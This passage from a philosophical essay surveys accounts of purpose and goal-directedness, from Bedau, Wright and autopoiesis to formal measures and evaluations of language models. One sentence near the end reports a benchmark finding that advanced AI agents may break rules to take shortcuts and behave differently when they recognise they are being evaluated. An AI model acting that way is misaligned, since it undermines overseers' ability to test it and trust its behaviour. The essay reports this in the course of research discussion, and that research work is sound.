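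On Bedau's rough account of "good for", if X is good for Y, then Y has interests of its own that do not depend on what anyone else values, and X promotes those interests or is part of them. Water is good for a plant in this sense, although the plant has no attitude towards water. A vortex in an emptying bath also needs a steady supply of water, but Bedau denies that the water is good for the vortex, because a vortex cannot be better or worse off.

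This view differs from saying that a system has a goal when people take an interest in it. There are surely organisms that nobody will ever discover, and they still have goals. Someone can also care very much whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl without giving the marble a goal.

Bedau offers value as a necessary but not sufficient condition for goal-directedness. He also allows that a system may qualify if a suitable person only believed or intended that it would be of value, which would cover a burglar alarm that never works. A further condition is needed because a pond that returns to its usual level after a flood benefits the frogs in it, but does not return in order to benefit them. The obvious one is that the benefit must help to explain why the system behaves as it does.

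### An effect that explains why the thing is there

Wright had already proposed an explanatory condition in 1973, though without mentioning benefit. On his etiological account (from the Greek for "cause"), the function of X is Z if:

1. X is there because it does Z, and
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Both can benefit a patient, since a doctor may detect disease from the noise. But animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they make noise, so only pumping is the heart's function.

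Wright gave a similar formula for behaviour. An animal does something in order to reach a goal if the behaviour tends to bring the goal about and happens because it has that tendency. The future goal does not have to cause the behaviour. A salmon swims towards a dried-up stream because swimming that way took earlier salmon to water, so the explanation holds even though this salmon will never reach water.

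The philosopher Christopher Boorse found a counterexample to Wright's definition of function. A hose in a laboratory springs a leak, and the escaping gas knocks out the scientist who would have mended it. The leak persists because it keeps the scientist unconscious, and the scientist is unconscious because of the leak. By Wright's conditions, keeping the scientist unconscious is therefore the leak's function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed versions that avoid this result by appealing to selection. For Neander, a biological trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it in the organism's ancestors. The leak has no function on her account because it has no such history of selection.

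The homeostat fits Wright's original formula well. Its final settings remain because they keep the magnets within their limits, and the magnets stay within their limits as a consequence of those settings. Ashby himself compared this process to natural selection. A defender of the selection view could deny that the settings have a function by following Justin Garson, who requires selection to act within a population, as when synapses compete in a brain. This requirement would exclude the homeostat, which tries only one combination of settings at a time, but it is not obvious why trying combinations in succession should prevent the result from having a function.

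### A system that maintains the conditions of its own existence

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis, or self-production, in the 1970s. In a living cell, chemical reactions make the membrane and the enzymes. The membrane keeps the reacting molecules together and the enzymes speed up the reactions, so the reactions produce the parts they need to continue. A thermostat's lever and capsule help control a flame, but they do not make the thermostat's parts.

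Maturana and Varela meant autopoiesis to distinguish living things from everything else, but they wrote that living systems were purposeless. Varela later changed his mind, and in 2002 he and Andreas Weber argued that an organism's concern for its own continued existence gives it purposes. *Living systems* compares the two resulting approaches, Maturana's and the "enactive" one, which differ on whether biologists need the language of purpose.

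Self-production seems to allow only two outcomes, continuing and stopping, which makes it hard to explain how some survivable states can be worse for an organism than others. *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (Di Paolo, 2005) adds a further condition, adaptivity, to explain this. An adaptive organism can distinguish whether a change is taking it towards or away from the limits of survival, and can act on the difference before it reaches them. A bacterium does this when it turns in response to falling sugar levels, long before it starves.

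Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, base purpose on self-determination, which means that the effects of a system's activity help determine the conditions of its own existence. They require self-constraint, where a constraint is a structure that directs a process without being used up by it, as an artery directs the flow of blood. The water cycle is a causal loop but does not qualify, because rain, rivers, lakes and clouds are only a series of changes to the same water. The heart does qualify, since it pumps blood through the arteries, and some of those arteries carry oxygen to the heart muscle. On this account, the function of pumping depends on what it contributes to an organism that in turn maintains the heart, and not on the heart's ancestors.

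Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, later judged this version too narrow because it focused on how organisms make and replace their parts. He now bases purpose on an organism's ability to control its internal processes and behaviour in ways that maintain it. For example, many bacteria make the enzymes for digesting lactose only when lactose is present and better food is scarce. Bich's account includes this control over when to make the enzymes, as well as their production.

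### A pendulum, a failing heart and a missile

| Case | Value | Etiological | Organisational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum in a draught | No purpose, since its return benefits nothing | No purpose, since it isn't there because it returns | No purpose, since it does not maintain its own parts |
| Heart that pumps badly | Failing, since the animal needs blood | Failing, since hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped | Failing, since the organism that maintains it depends on pumping |
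| Heat-seeking missile | Has a purpose through people who benefit from it or expect to | Has a purpose because its makers chose parts that would hit aircraft | Has no purpose of its own, only one that its users give it |

The three accounts exclude the pendulum without counting its variables or forces. They can also explain why an identical pendulum in a clock has a function, because a clockmaker put it there to keep time. But on these accounts, nobody can tell whether a pendulum has a function by examining only the pendulum. People who think goal-directedness depends on how a system works will think these accounts are about something other than goal-directedness.

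The heart is a harder case than the table suggests. Wright's original wording does not cover a heart too malformed ever to have pumped, because pumping can't explain why that heart is there. The selected-effects version can explain its presence by the pumping of ancestral hearts instead. Appealing to value gives the right answer for this heart but doesn't identify what hearts in general are for. A heart that also destroyed tumours would be very good for a patient, but a heart that doesn't destroy them is not malfunctioning.

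The organisational account has a different problem. If a heart's function is its present contribution to the body, a heart that contributes nothing seems to have no function to fail at. A defender can reply that the rest of the body still depends on having its blood pumped, and may retain fluid or narrow its vessels to compensate for a weak heart. This reply is reasonable for a patient who is getting worse, but less convincing for one who has lived for years with a mechanical pump doing the work, because the body now maintains itself without the heart's contribution. Defining function by history gives the clearest account of malfunction, because it does not depend on what the defective part is doing now.

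Suppose the missile turns away from an aircraft and heads for the sun. Someone who looks only at its behaviour may conclude that its goal was always the strongest source of heat. On the etiological account, the missile has failed in its purpose, because its makers chose the guidance system for hitting aircraft. Bedau can say much the same by appealing to what the makers intended. For an organisational theorist, the failure belongs to the people who launched the missile, because something that destroys itself when it succeeds could hardly have self-maintenance as its end.

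Nahas argues that all artefact functions presuppose agents with goals, so comparing organisms to artefacts cannot explain the purposes of organisms. He is probably right that a missile would not exist without people's purposes, but this only explains where its goal came from. A pilot trying to escape the missile still has good reason to say that it is now directed at his aircraft, even if everyone who launched it has died.

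### Whether the homeostat has anything at stake

In the homeostat, the angles of the magnets stand in for an animal's essential variables, such as blood pressure. Di Paolo criticised this comparison, as did Tom Froese and John Stewart in *Life After Ashby* (2010). Ashby set the limit at about 45 degrees, but he could have chosen 30 or 60. If a magnet stays past the limit for a week, the switches keep moving and the machine is no worse off. An experimenter can't choose an animal's limits, because an animal dies if its blood pressure stays too low, regardless of what anyone measures.

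On the organisational account, a system's limits have to follow from what it needs to keep producing and maintaining itself. Adding a fuse that destroys the homeostat's valves if a magnet stays out too long would not meet this requirement. The machine could then fail in a way that ended its activity, but the engineer would have chosen that danger too, and could remove it by taking out the fuse. Somebody else would also still have to make the machine's valves and supply its current.

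The criticism also applies to Di Paolo's light-seeking robots, whose existence did not depend on keeping the activity of their artificial neurons within its set range. In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* (2010), Di Paolo returned to this kind of model and asked whether a habit might count as an autonomous identity beyond the organism's body. A habit can strengthen the connections that produce it each time it occurs, and can disappear if it stops occurring. If this is enough, a robot might have a stake in keeping a habit even though its metal body has none. But many habits, such as smoking, persist even though they harm the person who has them, so an organism and its habits could have conflicting purposes.

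Some of Ashby's defenders say his critics have misunderstood the question he was asking. Di Paolo himself says in a lecture that Ashby was asking how organisms, and brains in particular, produce adaptive behaviour. The philosopher Stefano Franchi had read the homeostat as implying that living things are passive, "sleeping" machines governed from outside. *For Biological Systems, Maintaining Essential Variables Within Viability Limits Is Not Passive* (2013) replied that organisms have to work to keep their essential variables within limits, and that Ashby was studying adaptivity, which is related to autonomy but distinct from it.

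Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, criticise Froese and Stewart but also separate Ashby's framework from autopoietic theory. They argue that the two rest on different and often incompatible assumptions, so interpreting one through the other is a mistake. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, in *Autonomy*, distinguish behavioural autonomy, which concerns what a system can do, from constitutive autonomy, which concerns how it comes to be a system at all. The homeostat is evidence about behavioural autonomy.

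This defence works well for *Design for a Brain*. Ashby wanted to know how an animal that already had limits could learn to stay within them, and a machine with artificial limits was a fair way to test a mechanism for that. The defence is weaker for his 1962 argument about self-organisation, because he was making a claim there about how organisms arise. It also offers little help to anyone who cites the homeostat as a machine with purposes of its own, because if Ashby left open what makes an end belong to a system, the homeostat can't settle that question.

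### Returning to safety and anticipating danger

The homeostat changes its settings only after a magnet has passed its limit, so it can return to safety but cannot anticipate danger. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, make the difference between returning and anticipating central to their theory of agency. They place Ashby among those who equate agency with robust goal-directedness or self-stabilisation, and object that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all be stable or recurrent, although the standards for their persistence have different origins. This is a little unfair to Ashby, who was defining adaptation, not agency.

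Their theory distinguishes four conditions:

- Autonomy means that a system regenerates the constraints it depends on while exchanging matter with its surroundings.
- Goal-directedness means maintaining or reaching an organisation that keeps the system viable, which is narrower than the usual sense of returning to any state.
- Agency begins when the system also anticipates possible futures and adjusts its dealings with its surroundings accordingly.
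- Open-endedness is the ability to change which variables, actions and standards will matter to its survival in future.

López-Díaz and Gershenson start from a diagram of how a cell fabricates and assembles its parts, then remove some of the relations in it to get weaker kinds of organisation. Some of these kinds contain others, but some can't be ranked against each other, so they don't form a single scale from simple things to people. They then add time. A cell's parts wear out at different speeds, and the cell has to regenerate them while the processes that depend on them continue. López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that this gives a self-producing system a primitive form of anticipation.

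That last step needs more support. A cell that made an enzyme at a constant rate would replace its losses in time without responding to anything about the future. The better test is whether a system changes what it does before a threat affects it. A cow that reacts to cold air on its skin passes this test, but so does a heating system with an outdoor sensor, so López-Díaz and Gershenson also require the anticipation to come from within a system that maintains itself. Their proposed experimental signs of agency are provisional, but if they prove workable, researchers could test a claim that a cell is an agent by interfering with its anticipation.

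### A duplicate with no history

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, assembling a molecule-for-molecule copy of him out of other matter. The copy, Swampman, walks home and seems to recognise Davidson's friends. Swampman's heart pumps blood, but natural selection did not shape it, because he has no ancestors. On the selected-effects account, his heart therefore has no function, so it would not be malfunctioning if it stopped.

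Many people find it absurd to say that Swampman's heart has no function, since a surgeon would treat it exactly as she would treat Davidson's. An etiological theorist can answer that the surgeon only needs to know what keeps Swampman alive, not what his heart is for. The theorist can also say, as Millikan and Neander do in different ways, that the theory explains functions in the actual world, where complex hearts don't appear by accident. Similarly, chemists could keep the view that water is H₂O even though someone could imagine another liquid that behaved the same way.

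These replies are reasonable for hearts but less so for actions. If Swampman puts on a coat and sets out to buy milk, it is very hard to believe he has no purpose until he has built up some history. Even if a theory of what organs are for needs selection, a theory of intent may not.

Swampman is not a problem for the other two accounts, because food is good for him from the first moment and his body already maintains itself. A missile that lightning assembled in the same swamp would have no purpose on any of the three accounts, at least until somebody found a use for it. But it would chase an aircraft, which supports the idea that a system can be goal-directed without having a purpose of its own.

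### Flames and hurricanes

A candle flame melts wax, which rises up the wick, turns to vapour and burns. The hot air rises and draws in fresh oxygen. The flame therefore helps to maintain the conditions of its own existence, and it can fail to do so. A hurricane also helps to maintain itself. As moist air rises, its water vapour condenses and releases heat, which lowers the pressure and draws in more moist air from over the sea. If self-maintenance were enough for purpose, both the flame and the hurricane would have purposes.

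Organisational theorists reply that a flame is too uniform, because it has no set of different parts that make and maintain one another as a heart, lungs and blood vessels do. This seems right for the flame, but a hurricane has an eye, a surrounding wall of cloud and spiral bands of rain, all of which affect how air moves through the storm. Excluding the hurricane by the number or variety of its parts risks repeating Nagel's difficulty with pendulums.

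Bich's appeal to control is more promising. A hurricane maintains itself, but when it weakens over cold water, no part of it detects the loss and changes how the rest operates. A hungry bacterium does change how it operates. But this requirement closely resembles Ashby's second feedback loop, which changes the settings of the first when the essential variables go outside their limits. The homeostat therefore has this kind of control, even though it does not maintain its own parts. A defensible organisational account probably needs to require both self-maintenance and control, so it has to keep a good deal of what Ashby described.

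Requiring self-maintenance also excludes too much if the requirement applies only to individuals. A Pacific salmon swims upstream, spawns and dies. Spawning is clearly purposeful behaviour, but it does nothing to maintain the salmon. Organisational theorists can count parents and offspring as one system that maintains itself over generations. The etiological account doesn't need this extension, because on that account spawning has a purpose if earlier salmon left offspring by spawning.

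### The charge of smuggling in value

Cybernetics had promised to describe purpose without evaluating anything, but talk of benefit, failure and having something at stake brings value back in. Bedau does this openly, and he answers that the value in question is not moral. Water makes a plant healthier without being just or fair to it, and botanists can investigate plant health. He also considers the view, quoted from the philosopher J. Baird Callicott, that observers project value onto the world. Bedau replies that his theory only links purpose to value. If value is a projection, then purpose may be one too, and if organisms really have interests, then their purposes are equally real.

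Bedau's theory might also be circular, since some philosophers explain what is good for a thing by its natural purpose. Bedau replies that people can combine his theory with a different account of value, and that two concepts can shed light on each other even if neither is more basic. This deals with the formal problem of circularity, but his theory still relies on a judgement that plants have interests and vortices do not. He says that explaining this judgement would require a theory of value, which he does not provide.

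The etiological account can avoid the charge, because selection can favour effects that are bad for the organism. Some male mice carry a set of linked genes, the t-haplotype, that gets into far more than half of their offspring by disabling the sperm that lack it. It also makes males with two copies sterile or kills them as embryos. Selection explains why the genes disable sperm, so an etiological theorist can say that they do so in order to spread, although it does the mice no good. In a 1991 paper, Bedau argued against this kind of account with the example of clay crystals. If crystals can grow, break up and pass on their defects, selection may favour defects that help them spread. Bedau did not think that spreading was good for a crystal or that the defects were there for that purpose.

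Organisational theorists have more to explain, because the fact that an animal will die if its heart stops doesn't by itself mean that the heart ought to keep beating, any more than a flame ought to keep burning. They can reply that an organism succeeds or fails only at continuing to exist, and that nobody has to approve of its success. On this view, mosquitoes have purposes even if the world would be better without them. But Maturana accepted that organisms produce themselves and can fail to, and he still did not think that this gave them purposes.

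## Can goal-directedness be measured?

Maturana and the organisational theorists could agree about everything a cell does and still disagree about whether it has a purpose. An agreed way of measuring goal-directedness might help with such disputes. If people with different views of purpose followed the same procedure and agreed on the figures for a cat, a thermostat and a pendulum, goal-directedness would look like a property of the system, as mass is. This would favour those who think purpose is objective, though they would still have to show that the procedure measured purpose. If the figures changed whenever an investigator chose different variables or goals, that would support the view that purpose depends on the observer.

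### Disturbing a variable

Powers, the control theorist, devised a test to find what a system controls. The investigator guesses which variable the system keeps steady, disturbs that variable, and calculates how far it should move if nothing opposes the disturbance. If it moves about that far, the guess was wrong. If it moves much less, she looks for what opposes the disturbance and for the sensor that registers the variable. Finally, she blocks the sensor. If the system was controlling the variable, the disturbance should now have its full effect.

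For example, suppose a room loses 100 watts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. It is 5°C outside and the heater supplies 1,500 watts, so the room stays at 20°C. The temperature outside then falls to 0°C. If the heater kept supplying 1,500 watts, the room would cool by 5 degrees. Instead it cools by half a degree, to 19.5°C, so something has cancelled 90 per cent of the expected change. The heater now supplies 1,950 watts, which accounts for the difference. When the investigator encloses the thermostat's sensor in a small box kept at 20°C, the heater returns to 1,500 watts and the room cools to 15°C.

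The pendulum's result depends on whether the investigator includes gravity in her calculation. Suppose she applies a steady sideways force of one newton to a one-kilogram bob hanging on a one-metre string. If she leaves gravity out, she will expect the bob to move half a metre in the first second and keep accelerating. It actually settles about 10 centimetres from the centre, so the pendulum seems to control its position. If she includes gravity, she will predict the 10 centimetres and have nothing left to explain.

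A critic could object that the discrepancy in the first calculation would also disappear if the heater's response were included. The comparison alone therefore doesn't distinguish the thermostat from the pendulum. Looking for a sensor does, because gravity pulls the bob back without anything detecting its position. But this requires looking beyond outward behaviour, as it did with the Sun. The percentage also doesn't measure purpose. A thermostat that cancelled 99 per cent of the change would control the temperature more tightly, but nobody would describe it as having a stronger desire for a warm room.

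### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation that compares two kinds of description. A device description is a rule that gives an output for each input. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it, with some chance of a mistake at each step. An observer who starts by thinking the two equally likely can apply Bayes' rule:

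P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over all the agent descriptions the observer considers, and D is the corresponding average for devices. The averaging prevents an observer from settling the question with a rule invented after seeing the behaviour, since that rule is only one of a vast number that were possible at the start.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent could have any of the balloons as its goal, while a device could respond only to its own last move and whatever was in the next square. The odds below are calculated from the probabilities they report.

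| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy journey is stronger evidence of agency than the direct one, mainly because it was longer and so there were more chances for the agent description to outperform the alternative. The odds therefore measure how confident an observer should be that the triangle is an agent, not how determined the triangle was.

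Measurements of goal-directedness also depend on which descriptions the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned back towards a different one. A device description fitted this better than any agent description with a single goal. When Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that change goals, an agent description fitted much better than the device description, although the triangle's moves were the same.

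The method gives almost no evidence about whether a thermostat is an agent or a device, and Orseau and colleagues place it "on the knife edge". It can be described as a device that heats when the temperature is below the setting, or as an agent whose goal is to keep the temperature close to the setting. The two descriptions are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour, so the probability that it is an agent stays near the one-half it started from. More complicated behaviour can favour the agent description even if the system only reacts. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and consider the part that picks a move without searching ahead. Its rule is an enormous list of numbers, but an observer can predict its moves quite well by assuming that it wants to win.

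### If its actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The previous method considers only what a system actually does. The paper objects that this method might count a rock as an agent if it happened to fit a pipe exactly, since the rock would be ideal for stopping the flow of water. The rock would have been no bigger if the pipe had been wider, so it does not meet the proposed definition.

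They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left with a probability of 0.1. Because there is ice, the mouse ends up on the side it chose only three times in four. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse ends up on the side opposite the one it chose three times in four. Choosing left now gives the 0.70 chance. A mouse that discovers the change and starts choosing left was probably choosing right because of where that led, whereas one that keeps choosing right may only have had a habit of turning that way. Dickinson used much the same reasoning in his experiments with rats and levers.

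Suppose someone replaces a thermostat's heater with a cooler and leaves the wiring alone. When the room gets cold, the thermostat switches the cooler on, the room gets colder, and the cooler stays on. The thermostat has not adapted, so by this criterion it isn't an agent. But engineers who had known about the cooler would have wired the thermostat the other way round. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it as a single agent. They think simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them, which is close to what etiological theorists say about function.

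Ashby's homeostat seems to meet the criterion better than the thermostat does, because its settings adapted when he reversed a connection. If that makes it an agent, the criterion doesn't require foresight.

Kenton and colleagues' criterion gives a clear answer for the thermostat, which Bayes' rule did not, but the investigator must be able to change how the world responds and let the system learn of the change. She also has to choose which variables to include, and Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on that choice. The criterion gives only a yes or no, so it can't show that a mouse is more goal-directed than a homeostat.

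### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a graded measure of goal-directedness. It is how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that the system pursues a stated goal than by guessing at random.

A goal alone doesn't determine how good a system is at pursuing it, and MacDermott and colleagues didn't want to assume that every goal-directed system is perfect. For each level of success, they therefore take the most random pattern of behaviour that would achieve it. This is the "maximum entropy" pattern, and it assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its level of success. The observer then uses whichever of these patterns best predicts what the system does:

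MEG = max E[Σ (log q − log 1/n)]

Here q is the probability that the pattern gives to the choice the system makes, and n is the number of options it had. The sum covers all the system's choices, E is the average over the situations the system meets and what it does in them, and the maximum is over the patterns. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and 0.69 nats equal one bit.

Suppose that a mouse can smell whether some cheese is on its left or its right and has to go one way. If it picks the cheese side with probability p, the pattern that predicts it best also picks that side with probability p. The formula becomes:

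MEG = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) + log 2

| How often the mouse picks the cheese side | Average log probability using the best pattern | Average when guessing at random | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 80 per cent | −0.50 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 100 per cent | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |

At 80 per cent, the two terms are 0.8 × log 0.8 = −0.18 and 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.32, which add up to −0.50. MacDermott and colleagues give the same scores for this mouse. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is no more likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving such scores a minus sign if anyone objects to this.

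The measure has some sensible properties. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, and a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. MacDermott and colleagues also proved a result that bears on Taylor's question of why a torpedo's goal is the collision and not the wreck's arrival on the seabed. If the torpedo can affect the wreck's arrival only through the collision, it scores at least as high for the collision as for the arrival. This doesn't fully answer Taylor, because the two scores could be equal.

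Like the odds for the triangle, the score measures evidence. A mouse that makes ten left-or-right choices perfectly can score 6.9, ten times as much as a mouse that makes one. MacDermott and colleagues tested programs that moved around a simulated grid beside a cliff. The best possible program scored 37.8 when the goal was one square but only 21.4 when the goal was two, because a bigger target is easier to reach by luck.

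The measure doesn't solve the equilibrium problem. If someone nudges a marble to the left or right of the bottom of a bowl and counts the direction it moves next as its choice, the marble scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse, because it always moves towards the bottom. Dennett would object that physics can predict the marble's movement just as well without a goal, but this measure compares the goal only with random guessing. Orseau and colleagues' method does compare it with a mechanical description, which is a good reason to prefer that method for marbles. An investigator could refuse to treat the marble's movement as a choice, but then she would have decided that it has no goals before measuring anything.

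Anyone measuring goal-directedness also has to avoid goals that fit any behaviour. Abel and colleagues remark that someone could credit a rock with the goal of convincing observers that it is a rock. Similarly, anything that follows a fixed rule gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals over the results of actions rather than the actions themselves. For the same reason, they think measuring how strongly a language model aims at the text it produces would not be very insightful.

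### Rajcic and Søgaard's objections

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. Some of their cases involve goals the system cannot reach. If a maze contains no cheese, no route is better than any other, so a mouse searching hard for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. The same is true if every route leads the mouse into a black hole.

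These cases don't invalidate the measure. It gives zero when the system can't affect the outcome, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that a low score may mean only that there is little evidence. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that problems of this kind could easily be addressed. An investigator who suspects that the mouse in the empty maze wants cheese can put some in and watch what it does. She couldn't do the same for the chemists looking for an element that doesn't exist, so the old problem of missing goals remains in their case.

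The objection about grain is harder to answer. The mouse's goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that would stop it being hungry. An experimenter can rule out some of these descriptions by swapping the cheddar for mozzarella or feeding the mouse beforehand, but there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested. A score for reaching this cheese and a score for reaching food can both be right, because they measure different things. But the experimenter can't give a single figure for how goal-directed the mouse is without saying towards what. MacDermott and colleagues allow her to take the highest score over a class of goals, but she still has to choose the class.

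Rajcic and Søgaard then put two mice in the maze, each taking the other's decision into account. If the mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other decides. The standard version of the measure can't handle this circular dependence. Game theory provides ways to handle it, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limitation, since most animals, people and AI systems deal with others that respond to them. It stops investigators from calculating a score in many real situations, but Rajcic and Søgaard accept that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

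Another approach is to look for goals inside a system with a probe, a program that learns to read information from the system's internal workings. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained probes to identify which task a network had learned from the strengths of its connections. The probes did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network, because very different sets of connections can serve the same goal. That is a broad conclusion to draw from networks that only learned to sort points into groups. The probes were also given only the connection strengths, not the activity inside a network as it performed its task.

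Rajcic and Søgaard say that a goal-directedness score shows only how a system relates to the framework used to model it. They may be right, but a score can be relative and still objective, like the speed of a car. Once an investigator has stated a goal, a set of variables and a range of situations, anyone else can check her score. People who think purpose is objective can claim this much, but not yet that there is one right goal to state.

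### Separating ability from effort in language models

Researchers who test AI systems usually measure how well a system performs. Lassiter and Bent describe a common score for navigation. A system scores zero if it fails to arrive, and otherwise its score is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route it took. A system that takes 15 steps when 10 would do scores 0.67. The score is the same whether the system was unable to find a shorter route or didn't look for one.

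Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these possibilities. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the capabilities it has for a given goal:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result the model should achieve if it made full use of its abilities. If stacking two blocks at random gives a tower 15 centimetres high on average, a model that could build towers of 16.8 centimetres but builds towers of 16.2 scores 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by making full use of them.

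To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues first tested each skill separately. The models worked in a text-based world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. One task was to build the highest possible tower from two blocks, which required good measurements. Another was to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. In a harder version, the model had to build those towers while the program replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. A final task combined all these demands.

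Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind 30 times on each task and each separate skill. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then took none and built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

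High ability also did not guarantee high goal-directedness. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a tower as instructed, but they did no better than other models when they also had to plan it, so they got lower goal-directedness scores. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable property of each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities would have allowed.

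Everitt and colleagues tested whether the models did worse on the larger tasks only because they had more text to keep track of. They led the Gemini models through every step in one long conversation, and the models generally did better than when left to do the whole task. It is harder to rule out that the models had other goals. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that measured each block once may have been pursuing that aim well. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and say they measured directedness only towards the goal in the prompt. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model is weakly goal-directed in general.

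Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined a test of behaviour with probes. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to find its way to a goal square on grids between 7 and 15 squares wide. Its moves got worse as the grids became larger and more like mazes. But it did equally well when they rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal, so it wasn't simply favouring certain directions.

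In tests by Arghal and colleagues, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs when a locked door blocked the way. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. An observer could say that the model had acquired a second goal, or that it had failed to notice that the key was useless. Its 98.9 per cent success rate in reaching the goal square fits either explanation.

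Arghal and colleagues' probes had more success than Rajcic and Søgaard's. From the model's internal activity, they recovered a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal. They also recovered plans for several moves ahead. The model's actions broadly agreed with what the probes found. After the model had reasoned in words about its next step, the map became less prominent in its internal activity and the next action became more prominent. This is some of the best evidence so far that a language model can represent the goal it is given. It doesn't show that anything in the model directs it towards the goal as a shopper's list directs what goes in the basket, because a model that was merely describing the grid would also need to represent where the goal was.

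These figures don't describe the most capable systems of late 2026. GPT-OSS-20B is well behind them, and the eight models in the earlier study are older still. With newer models, the test itself may also change the result. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), which presents a benchmark for whether AI agents break rules to take useful shortcuts, notes that the most advanced models can reason about being evaluated and may behave differently when they do.

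### What the scores leave out about intent

Persistence may be the part of goal-directedness closest to commitment, which intent requires. Everitt and colleagues tested it by asking models to build a tower of 15 blocks that fell when it reached a certain height. The models could give up or start again. Those that rebuilt tended to score higher on the main tasks, except for the Gemini models. Another test used the number of times a model measured a single block as a sign of persistence. Some of the weaker models got stuck in a loop and repeated the same action, which made them look extremely persistent, so Everitt and colleagues reported medians to limit the effect.

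Someone committed to a plan keeps to it for a reason and can drop it when the reason no longer applies. Counting repeated attempts can't distinguish this commitment from a loop. Under Chiappetta and Mahari's Functional Intentionality Test, evaluators at least look for foresight as well as persistence.

The scores can also fail to distinguish side effects from intended results. Bob, who burned down his garage for the insurance, intended to get the money but not to destroy Alice's car. Suppose he would always start the fire in his situation, and the fire would always bring both results. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness then gives him the same score for destroying the car as for collecting the money, because each goal predicts his choice equally well. To separate them, an investigator would have to find out what he would do if the car were parked elsewhere or the insurance had lapsed. If his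 choice depended only on the insurance, he would score higher for the money. The investigator would then have good evidence of what Bob was after, but still wouldn't know whether he had decided a week earlier or only as he struck the match.

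## Can a system without a central controller have purposes?

An investigator could score a swarm of bees for goal-directedness much as she would score a mouse, except that the goal would be the roomiest hollow tree nearby instead of cheese. When a mouse scores well, people assume that something in its head was seeking the cheese. But a swarm consists of thousands of separate animals, and none of them directs the rest.

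Someone who thinks that purpose needs an inner state may deny that the swarm has a purpose, because no part of it holds the goal. On this view, such a system can only behave as if it had a purpose.

The human brain may also lack a central controller, which is the best reply to the claim that purpose requires one. In a common type of model of primate decision-making, described in a honeybee study by Seeley et al. (2011), separate populations of neurons gather noisy evidence for different options, and each suppresses the others more strongly as it becomes more active. The first population to pass a threshold settles the choice, and no neuron compares the options. If people have purposes and their brains work like this, purpose can't require a central controller.

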